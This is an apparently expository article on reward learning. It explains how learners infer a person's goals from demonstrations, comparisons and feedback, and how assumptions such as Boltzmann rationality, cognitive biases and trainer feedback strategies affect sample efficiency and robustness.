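# Assuming a Model of the Human: Sample Efficiency and Robustness in Learning from People

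## How a learner infers what a person wants, and why it needs a model of the person

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system infers a person's goal from their behaviour or feedback, so that nobody has to write the goal in code. The goal is represented as a reward function, which gives each situation or course of action a number for how much the person wants it. Nobody can observe this function directly. The system, or learner, has only a record of what the person did. To infer what the person wants from that record, it needs a human model, which is an assumption about how wants turn into actions.

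A detailed model of the human lets the learner infer a lot from each observation, so it needs little data. Researchers call this sample efficiency. But people may not behave as the model assumes, and then the same detail can lead the learner to a wrong answer. Robustness is how well the learner still does in that case.

### What the learner observes

Demonstrations are among the most established sources of evidence about what a person wants. A person parks a car or steers a robot arm, and the learner looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a known reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it.

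Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that a reward function transfers better than copied actions. When the surroundings change, the system can compute a new plan from the reward function, whereas the old actions may no longer fit. Whether a wrong reward function is acceptable depends on the purpose, as Skalse and Abate explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). It is acceptable to someone who wants a machine to imitate an expert, as long as the imitation is good, but not to someone who wants to find out the expert's preferences, for whom the human model matters a great deal.

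Demonstrations can be slow and difficult to give, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes, following earlier work. Comparisons take less effort because the person only has to pick the better of two pieces of behaviour, or of two answers from a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, developers use many such picks to train a reward model (typically a neural network that scores outputs) and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls the collection of human data a critical bottleneck of the method, which is the practical reason to care about sample efficiency.

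Approval is an even looser signal. A trainer watches the system act and responds with praise or criticism, roughly as one trains a dog. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues studied this kind of teaching, in which the trainer communicates only through positive and negative feedback.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that different kinds of feedback can all be treated as choices. A person who compares two trajectories chooses between two visible options. A person who demonstrates a route chooses it over every other route they could have taken. A person who switches a robot off chooses not to leave it running, so the learner can infer that stopping had a higher reward than whatever the robot was about to do. More recently, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies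 this framework to six kinds of feedback, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

A model of the human also includes the options the person was choosing between, which is easy to overlook. The learner knows these options when it is given a comparison, but it has to assume them when it is given a demonstration, and as Jeon and colleagues point out, it may assume wrongly. If a driver takes the slow road because the fast one is closed, a learner that does not know about the closure will mistake this for a preference for the slow road.

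### Bayes' rule for rewards

The step from behaviour to reward is easiest to see in the Bayesian version that Ramachandran and Amir introduced. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function R before any data. It then updates:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(behaviour | R)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the learner's probability for R after seeing the behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing the right-hand side by a constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The last factor is the human model. For each thing a person might want, it gives the probability that someone who wanted it would have acted this way.

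Suppose an office worker takes tea or coffee from a counter each morning. The learner considers two reward functions, a tea lover's and a coffee lover's, and starts with equal probabilities. Its human model is that people take the drink they prefer 80% of the time. After one coffee, the coffee lover's reward function has a probability of 80%. After three coffees, the odds are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%. If the human model were instead that people take their preferred drink 60% of the time, the same prior and the same three coffees would give odds of about 3.4 to 1, or 77%.

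Multiplying the probabilities of separate mornings requires an assumption about the worker. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and acts by a rule that does not change with experience, which excludes someone who is trying things out.

They also explain why a learner should keep a whole distribution over rewards. Behaviour seldom fits only one reward function. In their small four-state example, at least three quite different ones explain the same actions. This kind of ambiguity is fairly benign because it is visible in the posterior, which stays spread over several candidates, but that spread doesn't reveal a wrong human model.

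### From strong assumptions to weak ones

How much a learner can infer about what a person wants depends on how much it assumes about them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop the fixed rule and consider a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They make only the weaker assumption that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. A learner can then identify the best choice simply by predicting that the viewer most wants whatever they picked last. But it cannot learn the rewards themselves, because for any method of estimating them, there is some viewer who satisfies the assumption and for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of observations.

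The stronger assumption is that the viewer chooses noisily, more often picking films they estimate to be better, and that these estimates approach the true rewards. The learner can then recover the reward values by counting how often the viewer picks each option, provided that it knows how noisy the choices are and fixes the sum of the rewards. A viewer who settles on thrillers for good stops giving evidence of how much less they like comedies, while one who still picks a comedy every tenth evening keeps giving it. The learner can use that evidence only because it has assumed how the frequency of a choice depends on its reward.

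Four kinds of learner recur in the research, and they run roughly from strong assumptions to weak ones:

- A pedagogic learner assumes that the person picks actions in order to teach it, which Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, contrast with a literal person who simply pursues the goal.
- A strategy-aware learner assumes that a trainer has habits in giving feedback, so that silence, for instance, can mean "correct" from one trainer and "wrong" from another, an idea that *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* turned into an algorithm.
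- A noisily rational learner assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, by a fixed formula.
- An agnostic learner fits the person's way of planning from data with a flexible model, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do, though it must still assume something, since with no assumptions at all even infinite data cannot identify the reward.

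The order is only rough because the learners' assumptions are not strictly comparable. Strategy-aware learners mostly learn from praise and criticism, while those that model the person as noisily rational often learn from demonstrations.

### What an assumption buys, in numbers

A stylised calculation shows the trade. It describes no particular system. Let a learner's error be

error = d/n + b

where d is the number of free parameters the learner has to estimate, n is the number of observations of the person, and b is the error that remains, however much data comes in, because the human model is wrong. Compare a structured learner with two parameters and a slightly wrong model (d = 2, b = 0.04) with a flexible learner that has fifty parameters and no lasting error (d = 50, b = 0).

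| Observations (n) | Structured learner | Flexible learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 1,200 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.005 |

Even with a wrong model of the person, the structured learner has a much lower error than the flexible one after 100 observations. The flexible learner matches it at 1,200 observations and has the lower error from then on. The structured learner barely improves after that point, with its error falling by less than 0.002 between 1,200 and 10,000 observations.

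The crossing point is the difference in parameters divided by b, here 48/0.04, or 1,200 observations. If the human model were four times better, with b = 0.01, the flexible learner would need 4,800 observations to catch up, and if it were four times worse, it would need only 300. Whether a strong assumption helps therefore depends on how much human data one can collect and how wrong the assumption is. The amount of data is a matter of budget, but the error is much harder to determine because b measures distance from a reward function that nobody can observe.

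The calculation favours the flexible learner by setting b to zero, which assumes that a learner with few assumptions will find the right reward function once it has enough data. The learner may still settle on the wrong one if several combinations of goal and habit explain the same behaviour equally well.

### What more data does when the model is wrong

A human model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters makes it match how people behave. Skalse and Abate formalize this by treating a human model as a function f that takes a reward function and returns a way of behaving. The person's actual behaviour comes from applying some function g to their true reward function R*. In this setting, a learner with unlimited data arrives at a reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*), so R_h produces exactly the observed behaviour under the learner's model. If f and g are the same function,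 the learner could not do better from behaviour alone. If they differ, R_h can match the behaviour perfectly and still be the wrong reward function.

The office worker actually prefers tea, but the coffee pot is nearer the door, so in haste the worker takes coffee on 60% of mornings. The learner still assumes that people take their preferred drink 80% of the time. After ten mornings, with six coffees and four teas, it puts the odds that the worker prefers coffee at 16 to 1. After fifty mornings in the same proportion, it puts them at about a million to one.

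Statisticians have a general account of where such a learner ends up. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a true distribution g and a model's distribution f over possible observations x, it is

KL(g ‖ f) = Σ g(x) log [ g(x) / f(x) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The worker's true distribution is 60% coffee and 40% tea. Its divergence is 0.10 from the assumed coffee lover (80/20) and 0.38 from the assumed tea lover (20/80). Both descriptions are wrong, but the learner settles on the coffee lover because it is closer to the truth.

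That is the general rule for maximum likelihood, the common method of picking the parameters that make the data most probable. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) gave conditions under which the estimate converges, as data accumulate, to the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the truth in KL divergence. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive this result and show that the estimate's scatter around that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the squared error around the limit shrinks as 1/n. The stylised formula takes its shape from this result. Its d/n term stands for the scatter, and b stands for the distance between the limit and the truth, which more data do not reduce.

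Bayesian learners do no better when their model is wrong. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. If that set contains more than one value, the posterior may not settle on any of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior concentrates near the values closest to the truth in KL divergence. Usually there is a single closest value, and the posterior narrows around it, which makes the learner look certain. Kleijn and van der Vaart also proved, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, that Bayesian credible sets (the regions that hold, say, 95% of the posterior) are not valid confidence sets when the model is wrong, so the usual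 error bars don't help.

Estimating the 80% figure as well would not fix the learner's mistake. The learner would infer that the worker prefers coffee and takes the preferred drink 60% of the time. This matches the worker's mornings exactly, but the worker prefers tea. As long as the model requires people to take what they prefer more often than not, no value of that figure lets it describe a tea lover who mostly drinks coffee.

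Some errors in the assumptions are much milder. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a common noisy model, being wrong only about how random a person's choices are has the same effect as multiplying the whole reward function by a constant. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change the ranking of plans. Strictly, this is not misspecification, since a different setting of the noise parameter would remove the error. The damage comes from errors that change which goal looks best. How large an error in the model has to be before it does serious harm is contested. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this by measuring the gap between assumed and actual behaviour in KL divergence.

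Procrastination is an everyday example of the problem. In a 2017 post on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working takes 1 unit of effort, and finishing brings a reward of unknown size that is very slightly smaller the later she finishes. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Alice cares about the task but does it on the last possible day.

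Steinhardt and Evans ran two Bayesian learners on her record. One assumed, as is usual in the field, that Alice plans optimally apart from some unknown amount of random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. An assistant acting on that estimate might reasonably have taken the paper off her calendar with three days to go. When Alice did finish, the learner could explain the whole sequence only by treating her as highly erratic, so its estimate of the reward jumped back to about where it had been before the nine days of observation.

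The other learner also allowed for the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically, giving outsized weight to immediate costs and benefits. It never became confident that she did not care. But someone had to think of procrastination beforehand and write it into the model.

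## Learners that assume noisy rationality

The learner that misread Alice's procrastination assumed that she planned optimally apart from some random noise. This is the most common human model in reward learning, and researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability that a person in situation s takes action a as

π(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a in state s and plan well afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably they choose better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

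With two options, the probability of picking the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the difference in value. A person with β = 1 picks the better option 73.1% of the time when d = 1, 88.1% when d = 2, and 95.3% when d = 3. Worse mistakes are therefore rarer. This two-option version is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers of language models use to learn from people's comparisons of answers.

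### Where the formula came from

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the Boltzmann formula to two ideas from psychology. In 1927 Thurstone suggested that people give each option a partly random score and pick the highest. In 1959 Luce proposed the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. This axiom implies that each option has a positive weight and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If the weight is the exponential of the reward, this is the Boltzmann formula. Thurstone's random scores lead to the same formula if the noise is independent across options and follows a Gumbel distribution.

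McFadden also points out that a single person with fluctuating tastes produces the same data as a population whose members have different but fixed tastes and never make mistakes. So a learner that fits a low β to many people's pooled choices can't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the exponential form differently. They wanted to infer taxi drivers' preferences from the drivers' routes. Many reward functions make a given set of routes optimal, including one that is zero everywhere, and drivers do not always choose the best route. Ziebart and colleagues required the learner's routes to match the drivers' on average in features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes do this, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which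 adds no further preferences. Under that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

They tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips that the learner had not seen, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. A model that applied the exponential rule separately at each junction reached 77.3%, and one that chose the route with the shortest estimated travel time reached 72.4%.

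Matching the features also guarantees that the learner's routes are as good as the drivers' on average, provided the drivers' reward is a weighted sum of those features. This holds whatever the weights are, and even if the drivers do not choose by the Boltzmann formula, but it does not guarantee that the inferred reward is correct.

According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), several groups adopted the model at around the same time for different reasons. One attraction is that it tolerates mistakes. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour has to rule out the true reward function as soon as the person makes a mistake, whereas one that assumes Boltzmann rationality only lowers that function's probability. Another attraction is that the formula applies to every type of feedback that Jeon and colleagues treat as a choice.

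The formula does not specify β. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work mostly left it out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, or chose a fixed value by rule of thumb. This has not changed much. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still describe a fixed constant as typical. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several types of feedback, simulates the people giving that feedback with hand-picked values of β, such as 5.0 for comparisons.

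### What mistakes reveal

Occasional lapses, like the film viewer's comedy every tenth evening, show how close two options are in value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved an extreme version of this in *Human irrationality*. One option is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth nothing. A perfect optimiser always takes the first option, so their behaviour carries no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so anyone who knew β and this probability could work out θ exactly.

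The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact probability, which would take unlimited data to learn. With β = 1, a person with θ = 5 takes the worse option about once in 150 choices, and a person with θ = 6 does so about once in 400. A learner would need many hundreds of observations to tell them apart.

Departures from rationality other than noise can be informative. Chan and colleagues also proved that, in some situations, an entirely predictable but irrational person's actions fully reveal the reward function when a perfect optimiser's reveal nothing about it. The irrational person in the proof follows a different pattern of actions for each possible reward function, so the pattern identifies the reward function. They concede that this example is contrived.

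The size of a preference matters when the learner has to plan in a new situation. Consider a gamble that pays θ with probability 2/7 and loses 1 with probability 5/7. It is worth taking if θ is 3, but not if θ is 2. A learner that knows only that the person would rather win than lose cannot decide whether to take it. Chan and colleagues use gambles like this one to show that a learner may need the exact value of θ to plan well after the environment changes. They also show that the learner could have learned this value from a Boltzmann-rational person but not from a perfectly rational one.

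### When β is wrong

To turn error rates into values, the learner needs the right β. Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses repeatedly between two options whose values differ by 1, and picks the better one 73.1% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 5 infers the difference d that would produce this rate. Since 5d has to equal 1, it infers a difference of 0.2. It correctly identifies the better option but estimates the difference at a fifth of its true size.

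More comparisons would not correct this. As *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) explains, the probability of a choice depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

A change of scale is harmless on its own, but it causes mistakes when the learner combines evidence from sources with different amounts of noise. Suppose a quiet road is worth 1 more to a driver than a busy one, and arriving ten minutes earlier is worth 0.5. The learner estimates the value of quiet roads from driving demonstrations, where the driver has a β of 1 and takes the quiet road 73.1% of the time. It estimates the value of time from on-screen comparisons, where the driver has a β of 5 and picks the faster trip 92.4% of the time. If the learner assumes a β of 5 for both, it values the quiet road at 0.2 and the ten minutes at 0.5,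 so it sends the driver down the busy road to save ten minutes. Assuming a β of 1 for both gives values of 1 and 2.5 and leads to the same mistake, so the learner needs a separate β for each source.

Ghosal and colleagues used simulations to study how much this matters. The simulated people moved around a grid of coloured squares, where each colour had its own reward. All the candidate reward functions had the same overall size, so a learner with the wrong β could not compensate by rescaling the rewards. One learner assumed that β was 1, another was given the true value, and a third estimated it in advance from feedback on four known reward functions, collected five times for each. When the simulated people were very noisy, the learner that assumed a β of 1 did much worse than the one that estimated it, which did about as well as the one given the true value.

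Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person slips and picks an option worth 1 less than the best. Under the true reward function, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β), which is 0.37 if β is 1 and 0.007 if β is 5. A learner that assumes too high a β treats an ordinary slip as strong evidence against the true reward function. If the assumed β is too low, the learner stays unsure for longer. In these simulations, its estimates of the reward values were then less accurate than if it had known β, but its plans were about as good.

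Ghosal and colleagues also argue that when a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function has the highest likelihood whatever β the learner assumes, but this is not true in general. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. A false reward function that ranks the same option first, but by a wider margin, can give the person's choices a higher probability. Their advice to guess β low does have other support. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that with little data, its learner did best when it deliberately underestimated how rational the demonstrator was.

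β also affects which type of feedback is worth asking for. A demonstration might seem the most informative, since the person picks one course of action out of all possible ones. Ghosal and colleagues found that this holds only for fairly rational people. A very noisy demonstrator will probably end up doing something that says little about their goal, whereas the learner can choose the two options in a comparison so that either answer is useful.

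They then tried their method on seven people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons for reward functions shown on the screen. The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose by using a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person did nothing. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The study is small, and the researchers could estimate β only because they had told people which reward function to pursue, which a learner outside the laboratory would have to infer.

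Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates how likely it is that the person's pick reflects a cognitive bias, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that contains it. The higher the estimate, the lower the β, and a comparison with a β close to zero has almost no effect on the learned reward. In a test on simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four, models trained with this method chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way. Part of the assumption about people now lies in the language model, which has to recognise the biases.

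### People with systematic biases

Boltzmann rationality allows for errors only in the final choice of action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action before choosing with some randomness. Real people also make systematic mistakes when they work out the values.

Chan and colleagues studied such patterns by changing the equation that a perfect planner solves. This is the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation s in terms of the situations s′ that may follow it:

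V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ discounts future rewards. The planner solves the equation by starting with a guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each bias changes one part of this update.

| Part changed | Bias | How the person plans |
|---|---|---|
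| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Favours better actions without always taking the best |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable outcomes are |
| Probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward r | Prospect bias | Is less sensitive to large amounts, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Sum of present and future | Extremal bias | Cares about the most intense moment, not the total |
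| Discount γ or number of steps | Myopia, hyperbolic discounting | Gives too little weight to later rewards |

The experiments used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function, which is needed to check the learner's answers. The measure was log loss (lower is better), the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function.

Chan and colleagues began with 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was. After 30 steps of behaviour, the learner did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one at one or more strengths of every bias except prospect bias. Many other strengths made learning harder, especially the extreme ones. The researchers used the best strength of each bias for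 this comparison, so the result shows that a bias can help, but not that it usually does.

A small gridworld illustrates the reason. A far-sighted person walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer square is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person goes to the nearer square if it is worth anything. Only the short-sighted person's walk therefore shows whether the nearer square is worth 1 or nothing.

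The same thing happened in a driving simulation, in which a car had to merge between two others. The four possible reward functions differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed, and guessing among them gives a log loss of 1.386. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, they all merged in much the same way, and the learner scored 1.383. When they planned only three steps ahead, it scored 0.690, equivalent to giving the true function a probability of about one half. The short-sighted drivers' reward functions were easier to infer because those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating something to a robot, but they did not test this.

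All of this depends on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues also ran a learner that treated the biased people as Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10. In some cases it did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In the gridworld, for instance, a person who plans at most four steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because they have not noticed a larger one further away. The learner infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

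Approximate knowledge of the bias recovered much of the loss. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and planning only a fixed number of steps ahead, did better than one that ignored short-sightedness. These results come from particular simulated problems, and Skalse and Abate have since proved that small errors in such parameters can lead to very large errors in what the learner infers in the worst case.

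The harm that Chan and colleagues found may be partly due to their high β. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted and fixated on the most intense moment. They measured regret, where 0 means the learner's plan is as good as if it knew the true reward and 1 means it is no better than random. Regret was 0.37 when the learner assumed a β of 1 and 0.05 when it knew the exact biases. Estimating β first closed most of that gap, bringing regret down to 0.11, even though β describes neither bias.

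Estimating β did not help with every bias. It gave no improvement with optimistic people, and when the optimism was strong, no combination of β and reward function came close to their behaviour. With extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model could fit the behaviour closely, but it did so about equally well with every reward function, so the learner could not identify the true one. A good fit therefore does not prove that the learner has found the right reward, although an unusually low β can be a warning sign.

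### Counting near-identical options

Another weakness of the Boltzmann model comes from Luce's axiom. Suppose people are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle, and a shop then adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour. One would expect half of them still to want the pony. But if all three options have the same value, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one third. No choice of β can fix this, because options of equal value have equal probability at every β. McFadden, who discusses the example and credits the objection to Debreu, concludes that any model that uses only the average value of each option will have this problem. To avoid it, a model must also account for how similar the options are.

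Robots face this problem all the time, since any movement of an arm has countless near-copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each option's Boltzmann weight by a measure of how many similar options there are:

P(option) ∝ exp(reward) / (total similarity to all options)

In the shop, each bicycle would count for half, which restores the pony's 50%.

In a test of this, people recruited online chose a route around an obstacle. When there was one route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same two routes plus two more on the right. The Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, while LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. Of the 37 participants, 41% went left. This differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one, though with so few people a moderate error in LESS would be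 hard to detect.

A learner that miscounts options also misjudges how much a demonstration reveals about the reward. The Boltzmann model gives a low probability to a movement with many near-copies, even under the true reward function, because the copies score well too. The learner then infers too little from such a movement and too much from an unusual one. In simulations, LESS learned better from simulated people who chose by the LESS rule, and the Boltzmann model learned better from those who chose by the Boltzmann rule, so the benefit of LESS depends on which rule describes real people more accurately.

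Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug in tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. The learner could not consider every possible movement, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When learning from one demonstration in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers across different samples than the Boltzmann model did, but only if the samples contained at most 100 movements. With larger samples there was no difference. When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations and the samples were small, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The true rewards were unknown, so the experiment could measure only whether the answers agreed with each other, not whether they were right.

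The pony example is relevant to a case in Ziebart and colleagues' paper, in which three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them begin with the same turn. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential rule at each junction gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because routes with equal rewards should be equally likely. But if the two routes that start together are almost the same, the reasoning in the pony example supports one half and two quarters.

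### Recent tests on people

Human data seldom test the assumption of Boltzmann noise on its own, because a model that fits people's choices badly may be wrong about what they value or about how they make mistakes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) deals with this by scoring its preference models in two ways. One score assumes Boltzmann noise, and the other counts how often the person picked the option that the model ranks higher.

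*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption that people plan over the whole future. Its learner assumes that people add up rewards over a limited number of steps, which varies with the situation, and use a rough estimate for whatever comes later. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. On street maps and traffic scenarios held back for testing, the action the new learner rated most likely matched what the person did 64.7% of the time for pedestrians and 71.8% for drivers, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard learner.

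This is good evidence that the standard model is wrong about how people plan. It is weaker evidence that the model leads to wrong rewards, because the new learner inferred a reward function consistent with the standard learner's. The two learners may agree because the reward is easy to recover in these tasks even with the wrong model of planning, or because they share some other mistake.

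## Learners that model how a trainer gives feedback

The simplest learners trained by a person's praise and criticism turn each response into a number, such as +1 for praise and −1 for criticism. TAMER, an algorithm from 2009, learns to predict the number a trainer would give each action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. A trainer can also stay silent, and it is less clear what number silence should get. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that a learner that scores silence as zero has no way to tell whether to keep the action, since zero beats −1, or try another, since that might earn +1.

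The meaning of a trainer's silence depends on how they give feedback. Many dog trainers reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour, so their silence means the dog got it wrong. If a trainer only corrects mistakes, silence means the dog got it right. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* therefore presents Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), an algorithm that treats feedback as a message to interpret rather than as a numerical reward.

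### A model of praise, criticism and silence

SABL assumes that the trainer has one correct action in mind for each situation. After the learner acts, the trainer judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then decides whether to respond. They praise an action that they judge correct, except that with probability μ+ they stay silent. They criticise an action that they judge wrong, except that with probability μ− they stay silent. This gives three likelihoods:

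| Response | If the action was correct | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1−ε)(1−μ+) | ε(1−μ+) |
| Criticism | ε(1−μ−) | (1−ε)(1−μ−) |
| Silence | (1−ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1−ε)μ− |

The two silence rates describe the trainer's strategy. A balanced trainer responds to nearly every action, so both rates are low. A reward-focused trainer praises correct actions and mostly ignores wrong ones (low μ+, high μ−), while a punishment-focused trainer punishes wrong actions and mostly ignores correct ones. An inactive trainer seldom responds to either.

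The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the correct action in each situation, rather than a reward function. It starts by giving every action equal probability, updates these probabilities with the likelihoods in the table, and takes the most probable action the next time the situation comes up.

Suppose a dog can run in four directions, each with a 25% chance of being correct, and the trainer misjudges 5% of actions (ε = 0.05). The dog runs left and the trainer praises it. Praise is 0.95/0.05, or 19, times as likely if left is correct as if it is wrong, so the probability that left is correct rises to 86%. The factor (1−μ+) appears in both likelihoods and cancels, so this ratio is the same whatever the trainer's strategy. Likewise, criticism is 19 times as likely if the action is wrong as if it is correct.

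SABL's closest predecessor is the algorithm in *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues). It also uses feedback as evidence about which action is right, but it learns nothing about what the trainer wants when the trainer gives no feedback.

### What one silence is worth

When the trainer says nothing, the silence rates do not cancel, so they affect what the learner infers. A reward-focused trainer might have μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. The probability of silence is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 after a correct action and 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 after a wrong one. Silence is therefore evidence against the action, since it is 6.1 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one. If the two rates are swapped, as for a punishment-focused trainer, silence is equally strong evidence in the action's favour.

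| Strategy the learner assumes | Silence if correct | Silence if wrong | One silence | Three silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.14 | 0.86 | 6.1 to 1 against | 232 to 1 against |
| Balanced (both rates 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | no evidence | no evidence |
| Punishment-focused | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6.1 to 1 for | 232 to 1 for |

Now suppose the trainer is reward-focused but the learner assumes the opposite. The dog runs the wrong way and the trainer ignores it. The learner's estimate of the probability that this direction is correct rises from 25% to 67%, so the dog runs the same way next time, and the trainer will probably ignore it again. After three silences the learner is almost 99% sure of a wrong answer. A criticism would lower the odds of that answer by a factor of 19, but this trainer criticises fewer than one wrong action in ten, and two silences are enough to outweigh a criticism.

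The balanced assumption is much safer because the learner ignores silence and so never misreads it. But a reward-focused trainer stays silent after 86% of wrong actions, so the learner learns nothing from most of its mistakes.

### Inferring the strategy

The trainer's strategy is seldom known in advance, so a second version of the algorithm, Inferring SABL (I-SABL), estimates the silence rates along with the correct actions. It is a mixture over several human models that differ only in their two silence rates.

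At first, a learner using such a mixture cannot infer from silence whether an action was correct. If it gives equal probability to the reward-focused and punishment-focused strategies above, the chance of silence after a correct action is the average of 0.14 and 0.86, which is 0.5, and the chance after a wrong action is also 0.5.

A reward-focused trainer praises 90% of the actions they judge correct, and a punishment-focused trainer praises only 10%. If the learner starts out considering the two strategies equally likely, one piece of praise makes the reward-focused strategy nine times as likely as the other. The learner does not need to know whether the praised action was correct, because the ratio is the same either way. If the trainer then stays silent in a new situation, the silence counts 3.7 to 1 against the action taken there. After two pieces of praise, it would count 5.7 to 1, close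 to the 6.1 to 1 that the learner would use if it knew the strategy.

For simple tasks, I-SABL allows any combination of the two silence rates and treats them all as equally likely at the start. It guesses the correct actions, works out which rates would best explain the feedback given that guess, revises the guess, and repeats until nothing changes. In each situation it picks the action with the highest value of

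α × (praise − criticism) + β × silences

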